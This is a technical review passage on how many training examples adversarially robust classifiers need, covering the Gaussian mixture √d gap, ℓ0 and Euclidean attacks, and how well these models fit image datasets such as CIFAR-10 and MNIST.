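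Without the restriction to linear classifiers, learning can be far slower. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) assume only that the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input and that few inputs have label probabilities near 1/2. They compare robust error with the best standard error, so their excess error includes an increase from the attack that no amount of data removes. Their minimax rate is the sum of a statistical term and this increase. For example, the label probability may change at a bounded rate, with the share of inputs whose label probability is within t of 1/2 at most proportional to t. The statistical term is then n^(−2/(d+2)), and the increase from a Euclidean attack is proportional to ε.

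With d = 10, halving that statistical term takes 64 times as much data, and with thousands of dimensions, more data hardly reduces it. If the label probability is rougher in some directions than in others, the roughest direction alone determines how the error added by the attack grows with ε, while the statistical term depends on an average over all directions. Zhang and colleagues also identify attack strengths at which any classifier with the optimal standard rate must have a suboptimal robust rate.

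Unlabelled examples can improve the rate if they come with extra features. In *Unlabeled Data Help*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) suppose that the learner sees these features during training but not at test time. The learner first learns to predict them from the ordinary input, which needs no labels, and then uses the result to label the unlabelled examples. If the extra features are independent of the input within each class, n labelled and m unlabelled examples give a minimax excess robust risk of order d/(n + m), where d is the number of ordinary features, so labelled and unlabelled examples count equally in the rate.

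The constants can still matter. Xing and colleagues ran a simulation with five ordinary and two extra features, 100 labelled examples and a Euclidean attack. Training on the labelled examples alone gave an excess robust risk of about 1%. Adding 500 unlabelled examples raised it to 1.3%, while adding 20,000 reduced it to 0.2%. With true labels for those 20,000, it would have been 0.05%.

They find that unlabelled inputs without the extra features do not improve the minimax rate. This is consistent with the earlier result that such inputs can replace most labels in the Gaussian model. Their worst case includes distributions whose inputs alone contain no information about the boundary, whereas inputs from two Gaussian clouds show the line through the clouds' centres. Their rate, like the plug-in classifier's, applies only when n is much larger than d, in this case larger than about d³.

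The minimax results for sparse models, where most coefficients are zero, concern regression. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) proves separate lower bounds for dense and sparse models and notes that the classification bound of Dan and colleagues covers only the dense case. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (Xie and Huo, 2024) shows that training on attacked examples achieves the minimax rate for prediction error in sparse linear regression under ℓ∞ attack, up to a logarithmic factor.

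In Gaussian classification, an ℓ∞ attack can make the problem sparse even when θ is not. If the learner knows the covariance is σ²I, soft-thresholding sets the weights for coordinates of θ well below ε to zero once n is large enough, and those coordinates stop contributing to the excess risk. In the earlier example with 100 coordinates of 1 and 9,900 of 0.2, σ = 5 and ε = 1/4, this happens once n is well above 10,000. The excess risk then falls like 100/n instead of 10,000/n. The worst-case rate still has d in the numerator, because every coordinate of θ may exceed ε.

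ℓ₀ attacks, which change a few coordinates by any amount, need a different classifier because the allowed perturbations do not form a convex set and a single huge change can overturn any linear score. *Robust Classification Under ℓ₀ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) proposes a classifier that discards the least robust coordinates, along with outlying terms that could dominate the score. For uncorrelated noise, its robust error approaches the smallest possible error as d grows. *Binary Classification Under ℓ₀ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) finds a sharp threshold in the number of coordinates the adversary may change. The attack has almost no effect on the best achievable error when this number is well below √d, but no classifier beats guessing when it is well above √d.

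This √d is the adversary's budget, counted in coordinates rather than training examples. When the signal is spread evenly and StdSNR is constant, each coordinate contributes only about 1/√d of the score's typical spread, so the adversary has to change about √d coordinates to shift the score by a comparable amount. Both papers describe the best error for a known distribution and give no rate in n.

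The results for unequal and multiple classes also mostly assume that the distributions are known. With two unequal classes, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that the best robust classifier keeps the weights Σ⁻¹(θ − δ) and only moves its cut-off, to half the logarithm of the ratio of the class frequencies, so a plug-in learner would have to estimate only one more number. With three classes, Dobriban and colleagues find that the best robust classifier can change abruptly after a tiny change in the distribution, which never happens with two. The argument for the d/n rate requires that small estimation errors change the classifier only slightly, so it does not apply directly to three classes.

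## How the gap changes with noise, attack size and dimension

The √d gap in the 2018 theorem applies to one setting of the model. Schmidt and colleagues hold ε fixed and let the noise σ grow like d^(1/4), so that one example is just enough for ordinary learning. They mention in a footnote that one could also study problems where ordinary learning takes more than one example. The gap is smaller in those problems.

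Two rough formulas from the earlier sections explain why. For a mean θ of length √d, an accurate classifier needs a number of examples of order σ⁴/d, and never less than one. A robust classifier needs about ε²σ², apart from a logarithm. Dividing the second by the first gives

robust examples / standard examples ≈ ε²d/σ² = ε²‖θ‖₂²/σ².

Above the 2018 noise level, doubling σ² doubles the number of examples robust learning needs but quadruples the number standard learning needs, so the ratio between them halves. Reducing the noise below that level also shrinks the ratio, because robust learning needs fewer examples while standard learning still needs one. The ratio is largest when σ² is of order √d, where it is of order ε²√d.

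### When ordinary learning needs n₀ examples

Carmon and colleagues describe the noisier problems with a parameter n₀, roughly the number of examples needed for a useful standard error. They keep ‖θ‖₂² = d and require

‖θ‖₂²/σ² = √(d/n₀), with √(d/n₀) far above 1/ε².

As before, this means σ² = √(n₀d), with n₀ = 1 as the 2018 case. They state three results:

- With n ≥ n₀ examples, the mean classifier has an expected standard error of at most 1/3.
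- With n ≥ n₀ · 4ε²√(d/n₀), its expected robust error is at most 0.1%.
- With n ≤ n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀)/(8 log d), every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2.

The first two hold once ε²√(d/n₀) exceeds some constant. The third restates the 2018 lower bound, so it averages over a Gaussian prior on θ, although the restatement does not mention the prior.

Ordinary learning needs n₀ examples, and robust learning needs about ε²√(n₀d). With ε and d fixed, a hundredfold increase in n₀ raises the robust requirement only tenfold, so the ratio of the robust requirement to the ordinary one falls tenfold.

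The proof of the first two results tracks one quantity, the mean classifier's average score divided by its spread. Its square is about

1 / ( √(n₀/d) + n₀/n ).

The term √(n₀/d) comes from noise in the new input, and n₀/n comes from noise in the weights. At n = n₀ the ratio is close to 1, which gives a standard classification error of about 16%. Resisting the attack requires a ratio above ε(d/n₀)^(1/4), and the extra examples are needed to reach it.

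The two guarantees have different targets, a standard error of 1/3 and a robust error of 0.1%. This difference doesn't affect the growth rate, but it changes the numbers considerably. In high dimension, ordinary learning needs about 5.4n₀ examples to reach a standard error of 1% and about 9.5n₀ to reach 0.1%. Comparing at equal error rates therefore gives a much smaller factor than comparing the guarantees as stated.

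The condition on √(d/n₀) is the same as requiring n₀ to be far below dε⁴. For ε = 1/4 and d = 3,072, the number of values in a 32 × 32 colour image, dε⁴ is 12. The theory therefore predicts a large gap only for problems that ordinary learning solves with far fewer than 12 examples. At n₀ = 12 the large difference in sample size has disappeared, but robust classifiers still exist, and a learner who knew θ would have a robust error of at most Q(3), or 0.13%.

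A large factor also requires classes that are extremely far apart. At ε = 1/4, ε²‖θ‖₂²/σ² reaches 10 only when ‖θ‖₂²/σ² is 160. At that separation, someone who knew θ would mislabel fewer than one unaltered input in 10³⁶.

The next table shows how many examples the best learner and the mean classifier need for an error of 1% at different noise levels, with d = 100 million and ε = 1/4. The numbers for the best learner are calculated from the exact formula of Bhagoji and colleagues, and those for the mean classifier from the formula for linear classifiers. As in the lower bounds, the coordinates of θ are standard Gaussian.

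| Noise σ² | n₀ | Standard | Robust, best learner | Robust, mean classifier | Best robust / standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 4,300 | below 1 | 1 | 73 | 208 | 73 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 6 | 220 | 520 | 37 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 540 | 5,100 | 8,100 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 57,000 | 190,000 | 230,000 | 3 |

At σ² = 100, one example is enough even for robust learning, so there is no gap for the best learner. The gap is largest at about σ² = 4,300, where one example gives a standard (non-robust) classification error of exactly 1%. It then shrinks, but by less than the factor of ten per row that the scaling predicts for the last three rows. At these noise levels the classifier also has to overcome noise in the input it is classifying, which the rough formulas leave out.

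The general lower bound captures little of this gap. It implies that robust learning needs more than n₀ examples only when ε²√(d/n₀) exceeds 8 log d, which at 100 million dimensions means n₀ below 18. The exact formula still gives a ninefold gap at n₀ = 100.

### Attacks of limited Euclidean length

A √d gap also occurs for Euclidean attacks when the noise is far smaller than in the 2018 setting, but an attack of Euclidean length up to ε√d removes all but a constant part of the mean. This is Kumano's result from the previous section, for linear transformers that learn from labelled examples in their input. Standard prediction then needs only one example, while robust prediction needs Θ(√d) examples, meaning a number between two constant multiples of √d.

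The theorem holds for transformers of any fixed depth. The error is the worst case over all rotations of the task, using the best transformer weights for each number of examples.

The upper bound again uses the mean classifier, which a linear transformer of any depth can compute. Suppose the noise is σ in every coordinate. After n examples, the learned direction is slightly wrong, and the error costs the classifier about

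σ²d/(2n‖θ‖₂)

of its average score, once the weights have length 1. With ‖θ‖₂ = √d this is σ²√d/(2n). Compared with an average score of √d, such a loss hardly affects ordinary classification. Under attack, the score has only a constant amount to spare, so n must be of order √d.

For example, when d = 10,000, σ = 1, the mean has length 100 and the adversary can move inputs by up to 98, the robust Bayes error is Q(2), or 2.3%. Training on one example gives a standard error of practically zero but a robust error of practically 100%. The robust error falls to 48% with 25 examples, 16% with 50 and 7% with 100. In a million dimensions, with a mean of length 1,000 and an attack of 998, reaching a robust error of 7% takes about 1,000 examples.

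For the lower bound, Kumano constructs a set of tasks whose number grows exponentially with d. Each task rotates the mean by an angle of order d^(−1/4), which is just large enough that a classifier built for the wrong task loses all its remaining margin. Each example gives information of order √d about which task is correct, but identifying one of exponentially many tasks requires information of order d. A learner with far fewer than √d examples therefore usually gets the direction wrong.

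This argument can turn the transformer's output into a direction because a linear transformer's prediction is linear in the new input. A nonlinear classifier has no such single direction, so the last step would not apply to it. The theorem therefore applies only to linear transformers, whereas the 2018 lower bound covers every algorithm.

When the noise is the same in every coordinate, the formula of Bhagoji and colleagues can fill this gap, because it also covers Euclidean attacks. Under the Gaussian prior, the posterior mean has a length of about √d/√(1 + σ²/n). An adversary with a Euclidean budget of ε√d can erase it completely as long as

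n ≤ ε²σ²/(1 − ε²).

With up to about this many examples, no algorithm has an average robust error much below 1/2. The expression is of order √d when ε is fixed and σ² grows like √d, as in the 2018 setting, or when σ is fixed and ε approaches 1 so that (1 − ε)√d stays constant, as in Kumano's. In the example above, the expression is about 24, close to the number of examples at which the mean classifier begins to do better than guessing.

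The Euclidean bound has no logarithm, because discarding coordinates doesn't help against a Euclidean attack and the mean classifier is already the best choice.

### The published constants at image sizes

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has d = 3,072. Put this into the 2018 theorems with ε = 1/4 and σ = d^(1/4)/32, the highest noise their upper bound allows. The upper bound, 64ε²√d, guarantees a robust mean classifier from 222 examples. The lower bound, in its simplified form, rules out robust learning when

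n ≤ ε²√d/(8192 log d).

The right-hand side is about 0.00005. A learner can't have a fraction of an example, so the bound rules nothing out. It first reaches one example at about d = 1.6 × 10¹³, roughly five billion times the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image.

The two bounds differ by a factor of more than four million here, mostly because of the noise level. The constant 1/32 makes the upper bound easy to prove, but it divides σ² by 1,024, and the lower bound is proportional to σ². One example is enough at this noise level, as in the earlier case with 10,000 dimensions, so the lower bound correctly rules out no sample size.

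With the larger noise that Carmon and colleagues use, and n₀ = 1, the lower bound reaches one example at about 3.8 million dimensions. That is still more than the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, a common input size for image classifiers.

Their upper bound does not apply at these sizes either. In its proof, the classifier has a margin of (√2 − 1)ε(d/n₀)^(1/4) standard deviations after the attack. A robust error of 0.1% requires a margin of at least 3.09, so ε²√(d/n₀) must be at least 56. For ε = 1/4 and n₀ = 1, this means at least 790,000 dimensions. At d = 3,072, the proposition's formula gives 14 examples, but with that many examples and a Gaussian θ, the mean classifier's robust error would be about 3%, not 0.1%.

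### The exact formula at image sizes

The exact formula gives usable numbers where these bounds do not. Because the factor depends on the noise, a comparison needs some rule for choosing σ. A natural one is to keep the 2018 baseline and set σ so that one example gives a standard error of 1%. Solving

Q( √d / (σ√(1 + σ²)) ) = 1%

gives σ² of about 23 for d = 3,072 and about 166 for d = 150,528. The table shows the resulting robust errors for ε = 1/4, again with a Gaussian θ.

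| Examples | Best learner, d = 3,072 | Mean classifier, d = 3,072 | Best learner, d = 150,528 | Mean classifier, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 48% | 49% | 100% |
| 2 | 8% | 18% | 41% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.9% | 20% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 13% | 80% |
| 9 | 0.004% | 0.01% | 0.9% | 21% |
| 14 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.9% |

At the size of a CIFAR-10 image, robust learning needs four times as many examples as ordinary learning, or five times as many with the mean classifier. At the larger image size, it needs nine times as many, or 14 times with the mean classifier. If the gap were exactly √d, the ratio would be 55 at the CIFAR-10 size and 388 at the larger size.

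With one example at d = 3,072, the best learner's robust error is 25 times the standard error but well below the 50% in the lower-bound theorem. In so few dimensions, many coordinates of the posterior mean are too large after one example for the adversary to erase. At d = 150,528, the posterior mean after one example is so small that the attack erases almost all of it, and the best learner does little better than guessing. The 2018 bound does not rule out robust learning from one example in either case, even in its original form and at this higher noise level.

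Thresholding, which the best learner uses, also saves few examples when the dimension is low. It reduces the number required from 5 to 4 at 3,072 dimensions and from 14 to 9 at 150,528, compared with 208 to 73 at 100 million.

Attack size matters about as much as dimension. Here ε is a fraction of a typical coordinate of θ, not of the range of pixel values. The next table uses the same noise levels and shows the smallest number of examples that brings the robust error to 1% or less.

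| Budget ε | Best learner, d = 3,072 | Mean classifier, d = 3,072 | Best learner, d = 150,528 | Mean classifier, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 49 |

In the theorems, the number of examples required grows like ε², so doubling the attack budget would require four times as many. For the mean classifier, raising ε from 0.25 to 0.5 multiplies the number by 2.8 at the smaller dimension and 3.5 at the larger. The increase is less than fourfold because a learner needs some examples even without an attack, and these are a larger share of the total when d is small.

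The choice of baseline has a limited effect on the figures as long as an error of 1% under attack remains comfortably possible. At the noise level n₀ = 1, with ε = 1/4 and d = 3,072, ordinary learning needs about six examples for an error of 1%, the best robust learner needs 18 and the mean classifier needs 20. At d = 150,528, the numbers are six, 32 and 44. At d = 3,072 and n₀ = 12, the edge of the regime, they are about 100, 270 and 300. The best robust learner therefore needs about three times as many examples as ordinary learning at both noise levels for the smaller images, and about five times as many for the larger ones.

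The gap rises again if the noise increases much further, but for a different reason. At d = 3,072 and n₀ = 40, the robust Bayes error is already 0.8%, so a learner aiming for 1% robust error must estimate θ almost exactly. Ordinary learning needs about 570 examples, the best robust learner about 6,400 and the mean classifier about 12,000. Schmidt and colleagues call gaps trivial when they arise because the data are no longer robustly separable. This gap is close to that case, and a target error of 5% would remove most of it. The √d gap, by contrast, concerns problems where some robust classifier makes almost no errors.

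The theorem therefore describes how the data requirement grows with dimension. If one example always gives a standard error of 1% and ε stays at 1/4, the best learner needs four examples at 3,072 dimensions (the size of a CIFAR-10 image), nine at 150,528 and 73 at 100 million, and the number increases without limit. *Robust Alignment* gives the factor simply as √d/log d, without mentioning ε, n₀ or the unknown constant. That expression equals 7 at 3,072 dimensions and 33 at 150,528, while the calculated factors are 4 and 9 for the best learner and 5 and 14 for the mean classifier. So in this model, robustness to attacks of this strength at image sizes requires between a few times and about a dozen times as much data.

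## How well the model's assumptions match image data

The experiment that motivated the √d theorem used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked versions of its training images. The attack changes an image in several small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error, while keeping the total change within the budget. The network labelled nearly all attacked training images correctly. It labelled 87% of test images correctly without an attack and 47% with one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same method reached a robust accuracy of about 90% on test images, close to its accuracy on training images.

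The drop from nearly 100% to 47% seems to come from a shortage of data, because the network could resist attacks on the images it had seen. The training method also plays a part. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found large gaps between training and test accuracy for three robust training methods. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two of the methods without any added images.

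Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since risen well above 47%. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) tested the network at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, which learned partly from generated images. At ε = 8/255, the usual perturbation limit for these images, its robust accuracy was 74.1%, and 76.4% after Wang replaced its final layer.

### Training on growing subsets

To see what difference the number of examples makes, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Each subset had the same number of images from each class and contained all the smaller subsets. For each subset size and test budget, they kept the best result over several training budgets and network sizes.

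On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. SVHN was large enough for both accuracies to level off, and standard accuracy did so with far fewer images.

These results show a gap for standard convolutional networks and one training method, but they do not show that the gap grows like √d. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images each consist of 3,072 numbers and MNIST images of 784, but the datasets differ in much more than dimension. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, also varied the number of training images, from 1,000 to the full set, but not the image size. Neither experiment can therefore measure how the ratio between the numbers of examples needed for robust and standard classification changes with d.

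Enlarging the images would not be a fair test either, because the d in the theorem counts coordinates with independent noise. Suppose we replace every pixel with four copies, so that d quadruples and √d doubles. A classifier for the large images can average the four copies of each pixel, and an attack with budget ε changes that average by at most ε. Conversely, an adversary can attack the large images as effectively as the small ones by making the same change to all four copies. A learner can therefore reach the same robust error on both sets of images with the same number of examples. A fair test would need images whose extra pixels carry new information.

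### Distances between classes

The √d theorem assumes that the classes are far enough apart, relative to the attack, for some classifier to resist it almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues measured this separation in four image collections by finding, for each image, the nearest training image with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversary can make two images identical only if this distance is at most 2ε.

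| Collection | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | First distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

(For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of a large photograph collection, they set aside a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.)

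Yang and colleagues also prove that a robust classifier exists when the classes are separated. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is robust to perturbations smaller than r, because a perturbed input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. This classifier uses the distance to the full set of images each class could contain, and a learner with a finite sample does not know that set. The theorem therefore does not show how many examples it takes to find a robust classifier.

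Bhagoji and colleagues applied their matching theorem to 2,000 training images from each of two classes per dataset: the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They formed as many pairs as possible of images from different classes that an adversary could make identical. For ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, there were no such pairs until ε was almost 0.5, so the smallest possible error on these images was zero below that point. At 0.5, an adversary can turn any image uniformly grey. For CIFAR-10, the smallest possible error stayed at zero up to ε = 0.2, more than six times 8/255.

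Under Euclidean attacks, adversarially trained networks had a higher error than the smallest possible error on the same images, and the gap widened as the attack grew. Training no longer converged for attacks beyond a Euclidean length of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. A network whose training does not converge fails even on its training images, so a shortage of examples cannot fully explain its errors.

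Large distances between images are weaker evidence for the model than they seem, because noise alone produces them. Suppose each image consists of 3,072 independent Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1, and both classes have the same mean. The classes are identical, so no classifier can beat guessing. Yet with 2,000 images from each class, the closest of the four million cross-class pairs would typically differ by about 0.4 in some pixel, which is six times the largest gap an adversary with ε = 8/255 can bridge. The matching calculation would therefore give a smallest possible error of zero, although the true value is 1/2.

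The smallest distance also shrinks as more images are compared. It is about 0.4 for the 4,000 cats and horses of Bhagoji and colleagues. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives 0.27 for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from all ten classes. Yang and colleagues found 0.212 in the full training set of 50,000. They acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distribution, but argue that closer pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. In a collection of traffic signs, the smallest distance is only 0.07, barely above 0.063, the largest distance at which an adversary with ε = 8/255 can make two images identical by perturbing both.

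Distance between classes also does not determine on its own how robust a network becomes. Ding and colleagues made three versions of MNIST with the same average distance between classes: digits with smoothed edges, the original digits at slightly lower contrast, and pure black-and-white digits at even lower contrast. Under attack, adversarially trained networks kept their predictions on 91.3% of the smoothed digits, 94.6% of the originals and 98.6% of the black-and-white ones. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when classes are several times ε apart, an image can be closer to some image of another class than to any other image of its own class, and a nearest-neighbour classifier then gets it wrong.

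The number of examples ordinary learning needs is a more direct check on the noise level. One example is enough in the 2018 setting, but in experiments by Ding and colleagues, standard test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 kept rising as the training set grew from 1,000 images to tens of thousands.

No single noise level σ makes the model match both how slowly networks learn from photographs and how accurate they eventually become. With d = 3,072, raising σ until ordinary learning takes about 1,000 examples would make the two classes overlap so much that even someone who knew θ would mislabel about 9% of unaltered inputs. Ordinary networks mislabel only about 5% of CIFAR-10 test images, even though they choose among ten classes instead of two. The earlier calculation at this dimension predicted a large gap only for problems that ordinary learning solves with far fewer than 12 examples, so the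 gap Schmidt and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 probably has other causes as well.

### Differences between class averages

An ℓ∞ adversary can erase any coordinate of θ that is no larger than ε. For images, θ is half the difference between the two class averages, so at ε = 8/255 the adversary can erase the difference in any pixel where the averages differ by up to 16/255, or about 0.063. If this is true of every pixel, no classifier in the Gaussian model has a robust error below 1/2.

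Schmidt and colleagues do not compare ε with the class averages of their image datasets. The table shows how much the smallest possible errors depend on this comparison when ε = 8/255 and θ is known. The calculation uses 3,072 pixels with independent noise of standard deviation 0.25, roughly the spread of pixel values in CIFAR-10, and draws the coordinates of θ from a Gaussian.

| Typical size of a coordinate of θ | Typical difference between class averages | Smallest standard error | Smallest robust error |
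|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | below 10⁻²⁷ | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0005% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.3% | 49% |

A fivefold change in the class averages takes the robust problem from very easy to practically impossible, while the standard problem stays easy. If the averages of two kinds of photograph differ by about 0.02 in a typical pixel, then under the model, robustness to perturbations of 8/255 is practically impossible. Real networks reach 74% robust accuracy against perturbations of that size with ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. For such a pair of classes, the model applied to raw pixels could be badly wrong about what is achievable.

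The Gaussian model can fail on image data because it allows the classes to differ only in their averages. Suppose that in one class of images the left and right halves have different brightness, 0.3 and 0.7, with the brighter side chosen at random. In the other class, both halves are 0.3 or both are 0.7, also at random. Every pixel averages 0.5 in both classes, so θ is zero and the classes are identical under the Gaussian model. A linear classifier, even with the best possible cut-off, mislabels at least a quarter of the images. But a classifier that checks whether the halves differ in average brightness by more than 0.2 is always right, and stays right for any ε below 0.1, which is about three times 8/255.

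Much of the information in photographs is probably lost when the images in a class are averaged. Some cats are darker than their background and others are lighter, so their average contains little information about what makes them cats. A network that responds to edges and shapes can use the differences between pixels that averaging removes.

### Correlated pixels

The model gives every coordinate independent noise of the same size. Among 10,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, this would put all Euclidean distances between images of different classes within about 10% of the average. For CIFAR-10, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* gives distances between classes that range from 3.61 to 18.57, a factor of five. Some of this range comes from differences in contrast between photographs, and some comes from correlation between neighbouring pixels, which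 tend to be bright or dark together.

For the mean classifier, we can work out what correlation does to the √d gap. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances of the noise along its principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), and define the effective dimension as

D = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

D equals d when all the variances are equal and approaches 1 when one direction has nearly all the variance. Copying pixels, as in the earlier example, does not change D.

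Suppose a typical coordinate of θ has size 1 and the noise in each pixel has variance σ². After n examples, the noise in the weights and the noise in a new input together add noise to the score with variance (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)/n, or σ⁴d²/(Dn). This is small compared with the squared signal, d², once n is well above σ⁴/D. The amount an attack lowers the score depends only on the size of the noise in each weight, so robust learning still needs about 0.64ε²σ² examples. If one example is just enough for ordinary learning, then σ² is about √D, and robust learning takes on the order of ε²√D examples, compared with ε²√d when the pixel noise is uncorrelated. This assumes that the noise along θ itself is not unusually large.

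In photographs, D can be far below d. The variance at each spatial frequency typically falls roughly as the square of the frequency, so broad patches of light and dark vary much more than fine detail. If this holds exactly for a 32 × 32 greyscale image, and we leave out overall brightness, D is about 70 instead of 1,024, and its square root is about 8 instead of 32.

A learner that also estimates the covariance can do better than the mean classifier by giving more weight to directions with little noise. In photographs, these are mostly fine patterns in which one pixel brightens as its neighbour darkens. An ℓ∞ adversary can produce such patterns as easily as any others, so directions that greatly help ordinary classification may help little under attack. AdvSNR accounts for both effects when the covariance is known, but a formula that depends only on d cannot.

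### What a learner already knows about images

The lower bound assumes that the learner has no prior knowledge of what distinguishes the classes, but a modest amount can replace examples. In the earlier case with d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 1/4 and every coordinate of θ equal to +1 or −1, the mean classifier had a robust error of 53% after one example and 0.03% after four. If the coordinates form a 100 × 100 image and the learner knows that θ is constant within each 2 × 2 block, it can average its weights over each block. This halves the noise in every weight, just as training on four examples would. One example then brings the robust error down to about 0.03%.

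Convolutional networks have a related kind of knowledge built into their design. They apply the same small filters at every position, so what they learn from one part of an image also applies elsewhere. All the networks in the 2018 subset experiments were convolutional, and they still needed more images for robustness than for standard accuracy. This knowledge therefore does not remove the gap, but the experiments can't show whether it narrows the gap because they didn't include networks without it.

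Pretraining on other images gives a network further knowledge before it is trained on the task. In the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and a pretrained one from 2019 has 54.92%. The pretrained network has 28 layers, against 34 in the other, so its size does not explain the improvement, but other details of training may have contributed. Pretraining moves part of the data requirement to a different collection of images, which the sample complexity of the new task does not count.

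### Pixels that are nearly black or white

Schmidt and colleagues noticed that MNIST was much easier to defend than their theorem might suggest, and they proposed a second model to explain why. In this model, each pixel and each coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. A pixel matches its coordinate of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ and has the opposite value otherwise. For d = 10,000 and τ = 0.123, each pixel matches about 62% of the time, and one example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%.

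Linear classifiers have the same difficulty here as in the Gaussian model. When τ is of order d^(−1/4) and ε is comparable to τ, they need about √d examples to be robust, up to a logarithmic factor. When ε exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data it is trained on.

The learner can remove the problem by replacing every positive pixel with +1 and every negative pixel with −1 before classifying. An attack with ε below 1 cannot change a pixel's sign, so this nonlinear step restores the original image exactly. The classifier trained on one example then has the same error with or without an attack. No such step helps in the Gaussian model, because pixel values vary continuously and rounding cannot separate the perturbation from the noise.

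To test the idea on MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with two fixed thresholds. The first outputs zero for pixel values up to ε, so an adversary can't affect the network by slightly brightening a black pixel. The second outputs zero unless the pixel is brighter than 1 − ε. Networks with this layer needed significantly fewer images to reach good robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1, the layer gave nearly the best robustness then known, even without adversarial training. The original network could have learned the same thresholds, so the improvement came from not having to learn them. On CIFAR-10, where most pixels have intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

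Ding and colleagues pushed every pixel value in CIFAR-10 towards 0 or 1, to varying degrees, then trained and tested new networks on the altered photographs. At a moderately strong setting, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.91 and 0.4 becomes 0.09, but people can still recognise the objects. Networks trained in the ordinary way were almost as accurate as before. With adversarial training, robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while accuracy on unattacked images fell from 85.4% to 80.0%.

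The reverse change, smoothing the edges of the digits, lowered robust accuracy on MNIST considerably. Using a training method that yields provable guarantees, Ding and colleagues reached a robust error of at most 3.00% on pure black-and-white digits, compared with 37.70% on the originals.

Ding and colleagues found that the limits on pixel values did not account for the differences. A pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction without leaving the valid range, which gives the adversary less room, so they tested this explanation by letting the attack go outside the range. The number of examples needed also depends on more than the distribution of pixel values. When every pixel in MNIST was fully black or white and every colour value in CIFAR-10 was 0 or 1, the relationship between robust accuracy and the number of training images still differed between the two collections.

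### Gaussian classes inside trained networks

Although raw pixels fit the Gaussian model poorly, the numbers a trained network computes from them may fit it better. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They added layers to a pretrained image encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, to reduce its output to 128 numbers. Every class in both datasets passed Mardia's test, which compares the asymmetry and tails of a distribution with those of a Gaussian.

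Emmanouilidis and colleagues kept the encoder fixed but trained the added layers to spread each class equally in all directions, and for ImageNet they also penalised departures from a Gaussian shape. The test results partly reflect that training, so they do not show that pretrained networks produce Gaussian classes by themselves. The paper gives average test scores of 0.027 for CIFAR-10 and 0.014 for ImageNet but does not state the threshold for passing. A pass means only that the test found no clear departure from a Gaussian.

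Their method fits a Gaussian to each class and computes how far an input can move before its label might change. The fit does not have to be exact. If the true distribution differs from the fitted one by κ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, the share of inputs with a correct and certified label falls by at most √(κ/2). For example, a divergence of 0.02 lowers that share by at most 10 percentage points.

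On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier labels 90.14% of unaltered images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 78.2% for Euclidean attacks of length 0.5 and 40.5% for length 1. The certified figures depend on an estimate of how strongly the encoder magnifies small changes to the image. They also do not cover the ℓ∞ attacks in the √d theorem, because an attack with ε = 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image.

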